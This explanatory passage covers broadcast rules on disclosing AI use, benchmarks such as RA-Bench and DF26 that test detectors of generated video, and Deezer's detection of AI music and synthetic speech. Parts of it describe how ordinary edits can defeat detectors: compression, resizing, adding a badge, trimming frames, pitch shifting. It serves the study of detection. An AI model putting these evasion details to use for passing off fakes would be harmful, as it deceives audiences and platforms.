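Drama and comedy have more freedom. If a British channel bought *No Big Deal*, the rule on factual programmes would not oblige it to disclose the synthetic cast. The fairness and privacy rules could still apply to a comedy that imitates real people. Broadcast and CableSat gives the example of *Deep Fake Neighbour Wars*, an ITVX show that put the faces of Kim Kardashian, Idris Elba and Greta Thunberg on comic impressionists.

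The BBC goes further than Ofcom for journalism. Its guidance bars staff from using generative AI for factual research or news stories, according to Broadcast's *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance*. Where staff follow such a ban, no label is necessary. For other programmes, the BBC's general AI principles, which Fortune (2024) traces to October 2023, emphasise transparency and human creativity. A commitment to transparency doesn't by itself settle whether a comedy producer should mention a synthetic actor in the opening titles, in the credits or nowhere.

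The Irish public broadcaster RTÉ (2024) makes a broader promise than Channel 4, to be open "by disclosing AI use in content and services". Taken literally, this covers any use of AI, in sitcoms as well as news bulletins.

### Misleading the audience and using AI

A duty not to mislead depends on what the audience will believe and whether it matters. A duty to label every use of AI depends only on how the broadcaster made the programme. The two can lead to opposite results:

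| Programme | Must not materially mislead | Must label every use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Factual film whose synthetic presenter is never revealed | Disclosure probably needed | Label needed |
| Interview in which AI disguises an anonymous person's face | Disclosure needed if viewers might take the face for the real one | Label needed |
| Sitcom with a synthetic cast | No disclosure needed | Label needed |
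| Real interview with background noise removed by AI | No disclosure needed | Label needed |
| Factual film in which an actor secretly plays a witness | Disclosure needed | No label needed |

The main advantage of the misleading test is that it also covers deception by people, as in the last row. It doesn't require a definition of AI, and broadcasters don't have to announce trivial uses, which is becoming more important as AI spreads through ordinary production. If every programme with some AI in its editing carried the same notice, viewers couldn't tell from the notice which ones had a synthetic presenter.

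However, the test relies on the broadcaster to judge what matters, and a broadcaster that wants to hide something has an interest in deciding that it doesn't matter. Regulators may also miss a wrong decision. ACMA says it monitors compliance with the radio code mainly through complaints, but Thy's listeners could hardly complain about a clone they didn't know existed.

A labelling duty is easier for staff to follow because they usually know whether they used a generator and don't have to guess how viewers will react. It also helps people who care whether a human is performing, even in a programme that nobody turns to for facts, such as *Workdays with Thy* or a sitcom.

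I think the best rule would combine the two. Broadcasters would label any synthetic performance that the audience could mistake for a real person's, whether in news, music or comedy, and would remain under the general duty not to mislead. This would cover Gaban, Thy and the cast of *No Big Deal* but not noise removal. It is wider than Australia's rule, which covers only hosts. The label should normally appear in the programme itself, at the start, except in the rare film where there is a good reason to delay it.

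### Will Britain require labels?

Britain has no general duty to label AI-generated content, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. The UK government considered labelling in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026. The law firm Simmons & Simmons reports that ministers preferred industry tools, standards and a working group on labelling to immediate legislation.

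There has been little visible progress since then. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for media, wrote to the minister Ian Murray about a promised taskforce on labelling. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she asked him to say by 30 October how far the government had got in setting it up and whether an interim report was still due that autumn.

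There is some public demand for a law requiring AI labels. Illingworth (2026), in *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer*, examined a government consultation on children's lives online. At seven events held for it, young people asked for compulsory AI labels more often than for anything else. The government's response, published in August, does not mention labelling, and none of the 23 peers who spoke in an October House of Lords debate on AI and children mentioned it either. The 14,000 in the title are the children and young people who answered the consultation as a whole, so the demand at the events may not represent all of them. Because the consultation was about the internet, a resulting law might not have applied to television or radio.

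## RA-Bench: how well software and people recognise generated video

Without a label, Thy's listeners could only have recognised her as AI by her voice. Viewers of unlabelled video, and platforms that want to check uploads, have the same problem. RA-Bench, a test set that Liang and colleagues released in August 2026, measures how well software and people can recognise generated video from the pictures alone. The team gave clips of wars, disasters and other crises to 19 detectors and 20 human reviewers. Most of the detectors did little better than guessing. The reviewers did somewhat better, but they judged real clips to be generated more than a fifth of the time.

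### What detectors look for

The oldest method treats a video as a set of still pictures. A classifier trained on real and generated examples estimates how likely each frame is to be generated, and the program averages these estimates over the clip. Most of the clues are too small for viewers to notice. Some generators enlarge a small picture in steps, which leaves regular patterns among neighbouring pixels. Fine detail can also go missing. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGC video detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features*, trace this loss to the way diffusion models work and list blurred edges and unnaturally smooth surfaces among its effects. Their software uses a Fourier transform to split each frame into coarse and fine patterns. If A(i, j) is the strength of pattern (i, j), the share of fine detail is

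r = (sum of A over the fine patterns) / (sum of A over all patterns)

and a low value suggests generation. The clue disappears if a new generator makes sharper frames. It can also mislead, because heavy compression removes fine detail from real footage too.

Other detectors measure change over time. DeCoF looks for inconsistencies between frames. D3 measures how the differences between frames change, much as acceleration measures changes in speed. Hong and colleagues compare how things look with how they move, and give the example of a hand that suddenly appears on someone's shoulder. Generators tend to lose these flaws because viewers dislike them. According to *VAE Rhythm* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), developers tune their models on people's preferences, so each new model removes more of the flicker and deformation that viewers notice.

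A general multimodal model, which accepts pictures as well as text, can assess a clip without special training. The user gives it some frames and asks whether the video is real. The model can use anything that looks wrong, such as nonsense on a shop sign or an impossible event, so it doesn't depend on the traces of one generator. But the clip must contain a visible mistake. Liang and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged fewer clips when the generator stayed close to its starting picture and kept people and backgrounds consistent.

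Developers can also fine-tune a multimodal model by training it further on labelled real and generated clips. RA-Bench tests two such models, Skyra and BusterX++. Fine-tuning can teach a model to spot subtler mistakes in generated video, but it can also teach the model to spot any accidental differences between the real and generated training clips. Clips from the next generator may not have the same mistakes or accidental differences.

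### Building RA-Bench

Liang and colleagues began with 675 public videos of real events, cut them into scenes and kept 1,830 clips of 3 to 15 seconds. Gemini described each clip, and the researchers turned the description into a prompt. They gave the prompt and the clip's first frame to nine generators, which continued the scene. Four of the generators are open-source, so anyone can download and run them, while the other five run only on their owners' servers. The generators produced 16,056 clips instead of the full 16,470 because some companies' content filters blocked requests. Seedance 2.0 produced only 1,524 of its 1,830 clips.

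The method imitates a plausible fraud, in which someone animates a genuine photograph of a disaster. It also makes the test fairer, because the real and generated versions show the same place in the same light and a detector can't succeed just by recognising the subject. The researchers removed the sound and converted every clip to the H.264 compression format. Some differences remained, including length, as the real clips average ten seconds and most generated ones are shorter.

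These clips aren't fully AI-generated in the strictest sense, because each one starts from a recorded picture.

### Seven detectors near or below chance

Liang and colleagues call seven of the 19 detectors traditional. These detectors produce a score rather than a written answer. The researchers used the developers' released versions without retraining them.

| Detector | What it examines | AUC in earlier tests | AUC, open-source generators | AUC, closed generators | Recall on closed generators at a 5% false positive rate |
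|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | Single frames | 81.4% | 47.3% | 42.2% | 3.4% |
| NPR | Single frames | 67.6% | 53.8% | 50.9% | 4.2% |
| UnivFD | Single frames | 89.9% | 41.7% | 39.9% | 1.1% |
| ForgeLens | Single frames | 92.9% | 64.2% | 58.7% | 9.7% |
| DeCoF | Change over time | 81.5% | 63.4% | 58.9% | 2.0% |
| D3 | Change over time | 77.7% | 53.8% | 35.1% | 5.3% |
| ReStraV | Change over time | 98.6% | 58.1% | 54.9% | 5.0% |

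In earlier tests, the detectors' AUCs ranged from 67.6% to 98.6%. On RA-Bench, the average across all seven was between 43.9% and 57.3%, depending on the generator. The earlier tests used different clips, so the gap doesn't measure a decline on the same material, but it does show that a published score is a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Among the six detectors that share an earlier test, UnivFD fell from second place to last and NPR rose from last to third, so someone choosing a product by its published score could easily have picked the wrong one.

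The last column matters most to a platform. At a 5% false positive rate, four of the seven detectors caught fewer than 5% of the clips from closed generators, which is worse than flagging clips at random. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 95% of generated clips would make the detectors flag, on average, between 83% and 92% of real ones.

An AUC below 50% means that the detector tends to score real clips as more likely to be fake than generated ones. This happened in 26 of the 63 detector-generator pairs. CNNSpot, for example, had an AUC of 31.9% on clips from the generator Runway. Given a random real clip and a random Runway clip, it would give the real one the higher score about 68% of the time.

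Reversing the scores would raise CNNSpot's AUC on Runway to 68.1%, but would lower its AUC on clips from another generator, LTX, from 64.0% to 36.0%. The operator would have to know which generator made a clip before deciding how to read its score, and would therefore already know that the clip was generated.

One likely reason the detectors rate real footage as more suspicious is that emergency footage is often shaky, dark or badly compressed, and they may react to such flaws rather than to generation. A further experiment fits this explanation. Liang and colleagues had the generator Wan 2.2 make the same scenes from text alone, with no real first frame. The average AUC fell from 50.9% to 33.4%, so the detectors rated the text-only clips as even more likely to be real. A real first frame may pass some of the camera's noise and blur on to the generated clip.

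The researchers ruled out two simpler explanations, that the detectors missed brief errors between the frames they sampled and that the results depended on chance variation in the clips. Concentrating half of the sampled frames on the moment of greatest change raised the average AUC by only about one point. Regenerating the clips with different random starting noise moved the average for each open-source generator by at most 1.05 points.

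### Models that answer in words

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the ten general multimodal models, with a balanced accuracy of 63.4%. Its results ranged from 74.5% on LTX to 54.3% on Seedance 2.0, so it did little better than guessing on one of the most realistic generators.

Other models mostly gave the same answer whatever the clip. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly identified more than 99% of real clips but under 5% of generated ones. When Liang and colleagues asked it for a rating from 0 to 100, the ratings had an AUC of 62.1%. It could therefore tell the two groups apart to some extent, but a user who asked only "Is this real?" would have learned almost nothing. The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family caught 19.7% of generated clips with one wording of the question and 100% with another, apparently because the wording changed its default answer. These tests date from June and July 2026,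 and newer models may do better.

Skyra's two versions had balanced accuracies of 68.5% and 69.5%, which initially made it seem the strongest detector, but its results depended on clip length. The first version had a recall of 33.8% on Wan 2.2 clips of varying length. When the researchers had the same generator make every clip about five seconds long, recall rose to 96.4%.

Skyra receives 16 frames, each with a time in seconds. When the researchers replaced the times with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, the balanced accuracy of Skyra's two versions fell to 54.4% and 54.9%. In data released by Skyra's developers, a final time of exactly five seconds correlated with one of the two labels, and the model had probably learned this correlation. A forger could defeat the model by trimming a few frames.

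BusterX++ had a simpler problem. It called nearly everything real and caught between 4.1% and 9.1% of generated clips, depending on the generator.

### What people recognised

The 20 reviewers were university students trained for the task. Each saw one silent clip at a time, in random order, and chose "Real", "Uncertain" or "Generated". They could replay the clip and look at a sheet of 16 frames, but they didn't know where the clip came from. Three reviewers judged each clip.

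The reviewers recognised 68.6% of clips from the open-source generators and 52.9% from the closed ones. Seedance 2.0's clips were the hardest to recognise, at 40.7%, followed by Kling's at 45.1%. The reviewers judged real clips correctly 71.9% of the time and labelled them "Generated" 22.8% of the time. If "Uncertain" counts as wrong, their balanced accuracy was about 66%, slightly above Gemini's.

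If 1% of the clips in a feed were generated and viewers judged them as these reviewers did, only about 2.6% of their "Generated" verdicts would be right. One reviewer recognised 18.8% of generated clips and another 87.5%, but all 20 did better on the open-source generators than on the closed ones.

All three reviewers labelled 1,080 generated clips "Real". Liang and colleagues showed these to two more people, who both also labelled 633 of them "Real". About half of the 633 came from Kling or Seedance 2.0. If all clips from a given generator were equally convincing and all reviewers equally strict, about 140 clips would have fooled all five people by chance. The much higher actual number suggests that some clips are much harder to recognise than others from the same generator, though differences in strictness between reviewers probably explain part of the gap.

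Gemini also did worse on these 633 clips, with a balanced accuracy of 54.7%, compared with 61.2% on a mixture of RA-Bench clips from the same generators in the same proportions. The traditional detectors' average AUC fell only from 49.5% to 47.5%, but it was already near chance. The evidence that people and software fail on the same clips therefore comes mainly from Gemini, which presumably relies on the same visible mistakes as people do.

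Crisis footage is very unlike television comedy. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) uses material closer to a studio programme, with one person giving an interview, making an official statement or talking to the camera. It has 271 real clips and 2,420 from seven generators, all silent and five seconds long. People correctly identified 52.6% of the generated clips and 76.0% of the real ones. On two older collections, made up mostly of manipulated or animated faces, they had identified 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes.

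Shykula and colleagues also tested nine face-forgery detectors, whose AUCs ranged from 44.0% to 69.7%. The developers had trained all nine on face swaps and similar manipulations of real video, not on fully generated scenes, so the low scores reflect less badly on these detectors than they would on ones trained for this task.

### What sharing does to the evidence

Few people see a generated clip in its original form, so Liang and colleagues imitated the effects of sharing on 150 of the real clips and their counterparts from all nine generators. They made the same four changes to real and generated clips: compressing each clip twice, in the VP9 and H.264 formats; halving its width and height; cutting it to eight frames a second; and adding a made-up news badge in the top right corner.

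| Version of the clips | Mean recall, fine-tuned models | Mean AUC, traditional detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.0% | 51.4% |
| Compressed twice | 29.9% | 48.5% |
| Compressed twice, half size | 7.9% | 46.4% |
| Compressed twice, 8 frames a second | 19.8% | 49.7% |
| Compressed twice, news badge | 14.0% | 49.1% |
| All four changes | 1.4% | 47.3% |

Most surprisingly, the badge cuts recall by more than half compared with compression only, even though it covers just a small corner and doesn't alter the scene. The fine-tuned models may have learned to associate news graphics with real footage. If so, a channel logo on a generated sitcom might have the same effect.

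The fall from 46.0% to 1.4% needs some caution because it mostly describes one family of detectors. It is an average over five set-ups, four of which are Skyra with different training or time labels. The fifth is BusterX++, which caught only 6.9% of the original clips. Eight frames a second is also much choppier than normal online video. But halving the size is ordinary for a site, and together with double compression, it was enough to reduce recall to 7.9%.

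Balanced accuracy alone would have hidden much of the decline in detection. With all four changes it was still 47.1%, because the models called almost every clip real and so were right about most of the real ones. A platform using them would have had few false alarms but missed nearly all the generated videos.

### Do other tests show the same pattern?

RA-Bench is an unusually hard test because it uses real first frames, emergency footage and detectors that had not been retrained. AIGVDBench, the larger collection by Ma and colleagues, removes some of these difficulties. They trained detectors on clips from one generator, Open-Sora, and tested them on clips from others. They ran more than 1,500 evaluations with 33 detectors and 31 generators.

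Ten general video classifiers scored between 89.5% and 100% AUC on new Open-Sora clips. Their averages over 20 open-source generators, including Open-Sora, ranged from 66.2% to 84.1%. Fresh training evidently helps, because these figures are far above those on RA-Bench. The classifiers are still weaker on unfamiliar generators, though, and can score far below their average on a particular one. NPR, for example, had an AUC of 100% on Open-Sora and 24.2% on AnimateDiff.

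Sun and colleagues retrained 15 existing detectors on the same Open-Sora clips and tested them on the speakers in DF26. The best reached an AUC of 70.4%. One version of ForgeLens scored 85.7% on AIGVDBench's open-source generators but only 60.3% on DF26. So neither old training data nor emergency footage fully explains the poor results on RA-Bench.

Accidental clues are a wider problem. Some companies put a visible watermark on the videos their generators make, and a detector can learn to recognise the mark instead of the video. Wang, Liu and Sun (2025) tested this in *RobustSora* by training ten detectors on 2,400 real clips and 2,800 generated ones with their watermarks in place. They then erased the watermarks from other generated clips and filled the gaps with software. Without the watermarks, the share of generated clips that each of the ten detectors caught fell by 3.7 to 9.4 percentage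 points.

The repair software could itself have confused the detectors, so Wang and colleagues also used it on an equally large patch elsewhere in the picture. This lowered the detectors' scores by at most two points. In the reverse experiment, they added a copy of the watermark from OpenAI's Sora 2 to real clips, and eight of the ten detectors then flagged significantly more of them as generated.

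The detectors relied only partly on watermarks. The most accurate of the ten, DuB3D-FF, still caught 69.3% of generated clips without watermarks, down from 78.4%. Watermarks mattered more for Sora 2 clips, where removing them lowered scores by 11 to 14 points, compared with 3 to 6 for clips from Pika and Open-Sora 2. A producer who wants a presentable sitcom will probably use a service without visible watermarks or crop them out, so results on watermarked clips would overstate how well detectors work on a finished programme.

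### Newer detectors and the rhythm of the decoder

Developers of new detectors report much better results. The system by Hong and colleagues that compares appearance with motion had an accuracy of 94.3% and a recall of 96.3%, but they tested it on a collection they had built themselves. ReStraV had an AUC of 98.6% in an earlier test, then scored below 60% on RA-Bench. Only a test on someone else's clips would show whether the new system's performance also drops.

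In a November 2026 paper, Sun and colleagues give a better reason to expect progress. They look for a trace of the decoder, the part of a generator that turns compressed numbers into frames. A common type of decoder makes the first frame alone and the rest in groups of four, with one set of numbers for each group. Some positions in a group come out slightly more accurately than others, so quality rises and falls every four frames. Camera footage lacks this pattern because a camera records each frame separately.

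To find it, they use a freely available encoder and decoder to compress and rebuild 13 frames of the video. They do this 24 times, starting one frame later each time. The rebuilt frames match the video best when the software's groups line up with the generator's, which happens at every fourth start. Let e(k, j) be the error in frame j of the stretch that starts at frame k, and ē(k + j) the average error for that same video frame over all the stretches that contain it. Then

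r(k) = (1 / 12Ē) · Σ [e(k, j) − ē(k + j)], for j = 1 to 12

where Ē is the average error overall. Subtracting ē stops frames that are hard to rebuild from distorting the result. The sum leaves out frame 0 because the encoder treats it differently. For a typical real clip, r(k) stays nearly flat as k increases. For a generated one it tends to go up and down regularly, and the final score is the share of its variation that follows this rhythm.

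Two checks support this explanation. Real clips acquired the rhythm when the researchers passed them through such an encoder and decoder, and the score separated them from the originals with an AUC of 90%. Ordinary compression with the settings used by another generator, Grok Imagine, did not have this effect.

The method needs no generated clips for training, which removes one source of accidental clues. It reached an AUC of 76.2% on DF26, better than any of the 15 retrained detectors. Its score varied by generator, from 99.5% on Wan 2.1 to 66.5% on Seedance 2.5 and 57.9% on Google's Veo 3.1. Scanning the Veo clips at a higher resolution raised their score to 73.4%. For the median generator, a threshold with a 5% false positive rate caught 34% of clips. That is well above the traditional detectors' rate on RA-Bench, though the two tests used different clips.

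The researchers also trained a detector called CaDet. Besides ordinary real and generated clips, its training set includes pairs made of a real clip and the same clip passed through a decoder. Both clips are then compressed and resized in the same way, so the detector can't use file format to tell them apart. CaDet's average AUC was 95.8% on AIGVDBench's closed generators and 78.5% on DF26. Adding the rhythm score raised the DF26 figure to 85.2%.

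It also scored 88.3% on three closed models from 2026. But that test compared generated clips from public collections with the real speakers in DF26. The two groups may differ in subject and style, so the figure is weaker evidence than the results on matched clips.

To test whether the rhythm would survive sharing, Sun and colleagues took 250 DF26 clips and compressed them, shrank them and changed their frame rate. Moderate compression made little difference, and the score stayed above chance after they reduced the picture from 720 to 360 lines. But they mostly applied these changes one at a time, and they did not test the method on RA-Bench. Nearly still scenes also weaken the rhythm. On another collection, whose real clips had been reduced to 256 lines and 16 frames a second, every method they tried did poorly.

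They argue that the trace should last because viewers can't see it, so developers have no reason to remove it. That is plausible for a company that only wants attractive video, but a forger who has read the paper has a reason to remove it. Developers of a future generator might also remove the rhythm by accident if they change the decoder to save computing power.

### From short clips to a 24-minute sitcom

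All of these tests used clips that last seconds, so any conclusions about a programme like *No Big Deal* are inferences, though some are encouraging.

A detector that is unreliable on one clip could be quite reliable on a whole episode, provided that the operator counts the flags. Suppose a 24-minute episode has 288 shots of five seconds each. With a threshold that flags 5% of real shots, a filmed episode would produce about 14 flags, so treating a single flag as proof would wrongly label almost every filmed sitcom as generated. In the lower-resolution scan, the rhythm score caught 14% of Veo 3.1 clips at that threshold, so an episode made with Veo would produce about 40 flags. If the errors in different shots were independent, the two totals would rarely be close.

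Testing more shots doesn't help if a detector is no better than chance. The traditional detectors caught an average of 4.4% of clips from RA-Bench's closed generators at the same false positive rate. At those rates, they would flag about 13 shots in the generated episode and 14 in the filmed one. If a detector's AUC is below 50%, a longer programme makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Errors are also unlikely to be independent within one programme. A filmed sitcom uses the same cameras, lighting, make-up and colour grading throughout. If a detector mistakes a heavily made-up actor's smooth skin for a sign of generation, it may do so in every scene with that actor. The 5% rate would have to be measured across many different filmed comedies, because thousands of shots from two or three series would be weak evidence about the next one.

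Editing also makes the rhythm scan harder to use. The scan needs 36 consecutive frames, or 1.5 seconds at 24 frames a second, so software must first find the cuts and skip any shots shorter than that. Trimming the start of a shot shifts the rhythm without destroying it. Noise reduction, enlargement and a change of frame rate could damage it more, and YouTube then compresses the finished episode again. The scan time is manageable, at about 30 seconds per clip on a powerful graphics processor, or about 2.4 hours for 288 shots.

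Sitcom characters often sit and talk, which probably makes generated scenes harder to detect because the rhythm scan has little movement to analyse. But a sitcom's generated shots don't usually start from a photograph of a real event, which probably makes detection easier. In the Wan 2.2 experiment, the fine-tuned models detected 70.5% of clips made from text alone and 42.7% of those with a real first frame. Many producers start from a generated still, which Liang and colleagues didn't test, so it is unclear which figure is the better guide to sitcoms.

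Differences between shots, such as the changing name tag in *No Big Deal*, may be the most promising evidence in a sitcom, but none of these detectors uses them. A multimodal model could collect every view of a character, room or prop and look for changes that would be unlikely in a filmed production. Continuity errors in filmed comedies would cause some false alarms.

A useful experiment would take complete filmed and generated comedies, export them with the same settings, upload them to the same site and download them again. None of the programmes should appear in the detector's training data. The detector should score each shot as well as the whole episode, since a production may mix filmed and generated scenes. The experiment should also keep the soundtrack, because all three reviewers of *No Big Deal* complained about how the characters spoke. RA-Bench and DF26 both removed it.

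## Deezer's detector and the identification of generated audio

The video tests discarded the soundtrack, which may be easier to check than the pictures. Deezer, a French music streaming service, has scanned new uploads for AI generation since January 2025 and has shown listeners the results since June 2025. It reports far fewer errors than any of the video detectors made. Research by its staff makes that claim believable for a song taken directly from a known generator, but much less believable for the same song playing under dialogue in a sitcom.

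### From upload to tag

Deezer's software looks for traces that generators leave in the sound, so uploaders don't have to declare anything. The traces differ between generators, so the software can also identify the generator, according to Deezer's July company statement, *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The software covers the popular song generators Suno and Udio, and Deezer says it can add almost any other if it has examples to learn from.

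Deezer removes flagged tracks from its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, and puts an AI tag on the album. In July it said it would also delete AI tracks that are used for fraud or have had no streams for six months. A switch due by the end of the year will let users hide the remaining AI tracks from search results (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*).

Deezer (2025) counted about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in November 2025, or 34% of uploads. By April 2026 the count had risen to almost 75,000 a day, or 44%, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). In June it reached about 90,000 a day, and the share passed 50% on peak days. These figures imply that other uploads stayed between roughly 90,000 and 97,000 a day, so generated songs have mostly added to human ones rather than replaced them.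 However, all the counts come from Deezer's detector, and some of the rise could reflect better detection.

Few people seem to listen to these songs. They account for 1% to 3% of Deezer's streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across the catalogue. Even at the upper figures of 3% and 85%, generated songs would account for only about a third of all fraudulent streams. Deezer excludes fraudulent streams from royalty payments.

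Deezer says the tool misses about 2 in 1,000 generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At those error rates, about 99% of flags would be correct even if only 1% of tracks were generated. At current upload volumes, Deezer would wrongly flag at most about nine human tracks a day. It doesn't say which songs it used to measure the errors, or whether anyone had altered them first. It also doesn't say how many tracks on an album must look generated before the whole album gets a tag.

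### Why generated music has regular peaks

A typical music generator, like a video generator, ends in a decoder. The decoder expands a compact series of numbers into the tens of thousands of values per second that make up a digital recording. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by four researchers including Darius Afchar and Romain Hennequin of Deezer, shows how this expansion leaves a trace.

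Many decoders use several upsampling layers. A layer that expands its input k times inserts k − 1 zeros after each number and then smooths the result with a short filter. Suppose that k is 8 and the layer receives the same number 1,000 times a second. The steady input becomes a pulse followed by seven zeros, over and over, which is a buzz with energy at 1,000 Hz and its multiples. The filter could in principle remove the buzz, but it has only a few adjustable values and is unlikely to cancel every peak. For an input of f_s numbers per second, the peaks are at

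f = n · f_s, for n = 0, 1, …, ⌊k/2⌋

so this layer has five, from 0 to 4,000 Hz. Real music isn't a steady number, but the signals inside a decoder usually have a constant part that behaves in the same way.

The next layer copies these peaks along with everything else. If the layers expand the signal by k₁, k₂, … k_L, the final number of peaks is

⌊(k₁ · k₂ · … · k_L) / 2⌋ + 1

Encodec, a widely used decoder, has factors of 8, 5, 4 and 2, which gives 161 peaks. In a recording with 48,000 values per second, the peaks are 150 Hz apart.

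The positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's design rather than on the music it was trained on. The researchers trained the same decoder, DAC, four times, using three music collections and two random starting points for one of them. The peaks differed slightly in height but stayed in the same places.

A simple classifier can find them in four steps:

1. Measure the strength of each frequency in short stretches of the track and average the results. Notes change, so they blur together, while the decoder's peaks stay put.
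2. Subtract a baseline that follows the low points of the averaged curve, leaving only the peaks.
3. Keep the range from about 5,000 to 16,000 Hz, which excludes much of the melody and the highest frequencies, which MP3 compression removes.
4. Multiply the height x_f at each frequency by a learned weight w_f and combine them into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ w_f · x_f))

Training on real and generated songs sets the weights and the constant b. Frequencies where a generator's output has peaks get high weights, so a researcher can see why the software flagged a track.

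This classifier correctly identified 99.97% of real tracks and detected every song from the Suno and Udio versions in its training data. Among versions not in its training data, it detected at least 99.9% of songs from two older Suno versions but only 39.8% from one Udio version. The researchers suspect that Udio had changed its decoder between versions.

Deezer's production detector may do better than the published method. Deezer's page for the published code, *AI-Music Detection*, describes the method as one part of the work that led to that detector.

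The peaks show that audio passed through a decoder, but they don't show who wrote the song. In an earlier experiment, described in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) passed each of 25,000 existing tracks through nine versions of several decoders, then trained a neural network to tell the originals from the copies. Because both sets contained the same songs, the network could not simply learn that, say, classical music is usually real. But the "generated" examples were therefore songs by human musicians. The network could wrongly flag a band's own recording if the band had compressed it with such a decoder, and it would find no trace of AI in a band's performance of an AI-written song.

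Songs with only some generated parts are even harder to detect. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) reports that generated vocals and bass leave weaker traces than generated drums and guitar. A detector might therefore miss a synthetic singer with a human band, although listeners would probably most want to know about the singer.

### Ordinary changes to a song

Afchar and colleagues' neural network was 99.8% accurate on untouched files. They then altered the files in ways that ordinary software allows, without retraining the network.

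| Change to the file | Average recall, nine decoder versions | Recall, best-quality Encodec | Real tracks judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Equaliser | 95.5% | 95.1% | 99.7% |
| Reverberation | 94.1% | 95.9% | 99.7% |
| Slower or faster by up to 20%, same pitch | 77.8% | 72.5% | 99.4% |
| MP3 compression, 64 kbit/s | 48.5% | 7.0% | 99.3% |
| Pitch up or down by up to two semitones | 33.7% | 1.2% | 99.4% |
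| Added white noise | 33.2% | 23.0% | 99.9% |
| AAC compression, 64 kbit/s | 17.3% | 0.8% | 99.7% |

The values in the last column barely change, which is good for musicians but makes failures hard to notice. The network apparently detects familiar traces and labels a song "real" when it finds none. A "real" label can therefore mean that a person made the song or that somebody heavily compressed a generated one. The network also missed songs from unfamiliar generators. When Afchar and colleagues trained it on one family of decoders and tested it on another, recall was usually close to zero.

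Retraining the detector on altered files or new decoders reliably restored high accuracy, but only for changes the researchers had anticipated. They compare the necessary maintenance to updating antivirus software.

Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, found a neater fix for changes of speed. Playing a song faster multiplies every frequency by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, this shifts the pattern of peaks sideways without changing its shape, so their detector slides a template along the scale until it fits. They tested it on songs from Suno v5 played at 0.7 to 1.4 times normal speed. Judging by the published scores, the older peak classifier caught about 0.4% of these songs and the new detector about 58% when both were trained only on unaltered songs. Training on altered songs raised the new detector's recall to about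 98%. The new detector still needs retraining for each new generator, and the team didn't test it on compressed files.

Two members of the team work at Deezer Research. The team's paper recommends that a person review a detector's findings, because a false accusation can irreparably harm a musician. Wendel, by contrast, says Deezer automatically removes flagged songs from recommendations.

### Three rock songs and 9,000 listeners

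Deezer often promotes its tags with the claim that 97% of people can't tell generated music from human music. The figure comes from an online survey of 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 in eight countries, which Ipsos carried out for Deezer from 6 to 10 October 2025. Participants heard three tracks, two generated and one real, and had to decide whether each was fully AI-generated. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three were rock and the real one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

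"Failed" presumably means getting at least one of the three wrong. Someone who couldn't hear a difference and flipped a coin for each track would fail 87.5% of the time, so a 97% failure rate is worse than guessing. The songs probably misled listeners, perhaps because the generated ones sounded polished or the 1970 recording sounded odd. The answers for each track would settle this, but Deezer hasn't published them.

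The survey shows that a broad public can mistake some generated rock for human-made music. The large sample makes the result precise for these three songs but provides little evidence about others. Estimating how well people recognise generated music in general would require many songs from several genres and generators, with each listener hearing a random selection. Listeners might also recognise generated music more easily from full songs, since a short excerpt may contain neither the garbled lyrics nor the physically impossible playing that *MUSEBENCH* (2026) lists among the signs of generation.

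People also underestimate how much generated music they have saved. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated songs. Deezer found that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined it in October had at least one in their playlists. The two groups are different, and the 57% includes anyone with even one forgotten track in a library of thousands.

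### Synthetic voices

Comedy and drama depend more on speech than on music, and speech generators can leave similar peaks. *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (2026) found them near 6,000 and 10,000 Hz in 200 recordings from the generator CosyVoice2. But recordings that have circulated online are a serious problem for speech detectors.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ITW*, collected 24,529 speech segments by 180 public figures in 14 languages from seven platforms, including YouTube and TikTok. About a quarter were fake. The researchers tested 11 detectors and reported the equal error rate, the error rate when the threshold is set so that a detector misses fakes and wrongly flags real recordings at the same rate. Guessing gives 50%. On an older laboratory collection, most of the detectors had rates below 8%, and the best had 0.15%. On the new recordings,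 all 11 had rates between 40% and 50%, and the detector that had done best on the older collection had 49.4%.

When Li and colleagues retrained that detector on a different dataset, SpoofCeleb, its error rate fell to 27.7%, which is still too high for a platform that wants to label clips automatically. The researchers counted a clip as fake if its maker said it was or if the words were clearly out of character for the speaker, so the clips they counted as fake may include many jokes and few subtle forgeries, and some labels may be wrong.

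Commercial detectors may be better. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a vendor's paper, cites a leaderboard on which 13 systems score above 95%. It is unclear whether they would do as well on Li and colleagues' recordings.

Human listeners do better than chance at identifying generated speech, but not by much. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online game, who heard one English clip at a time. The players recognised 71.2% of fakes from 138 speech systems and 64.1% of real recordings. A detector reached 94.5% on the same clips, which came mostly from published research collections. Players recognised only 61.3% of fakes from commercial generators, the kind CADA used to clone Thy's voice.

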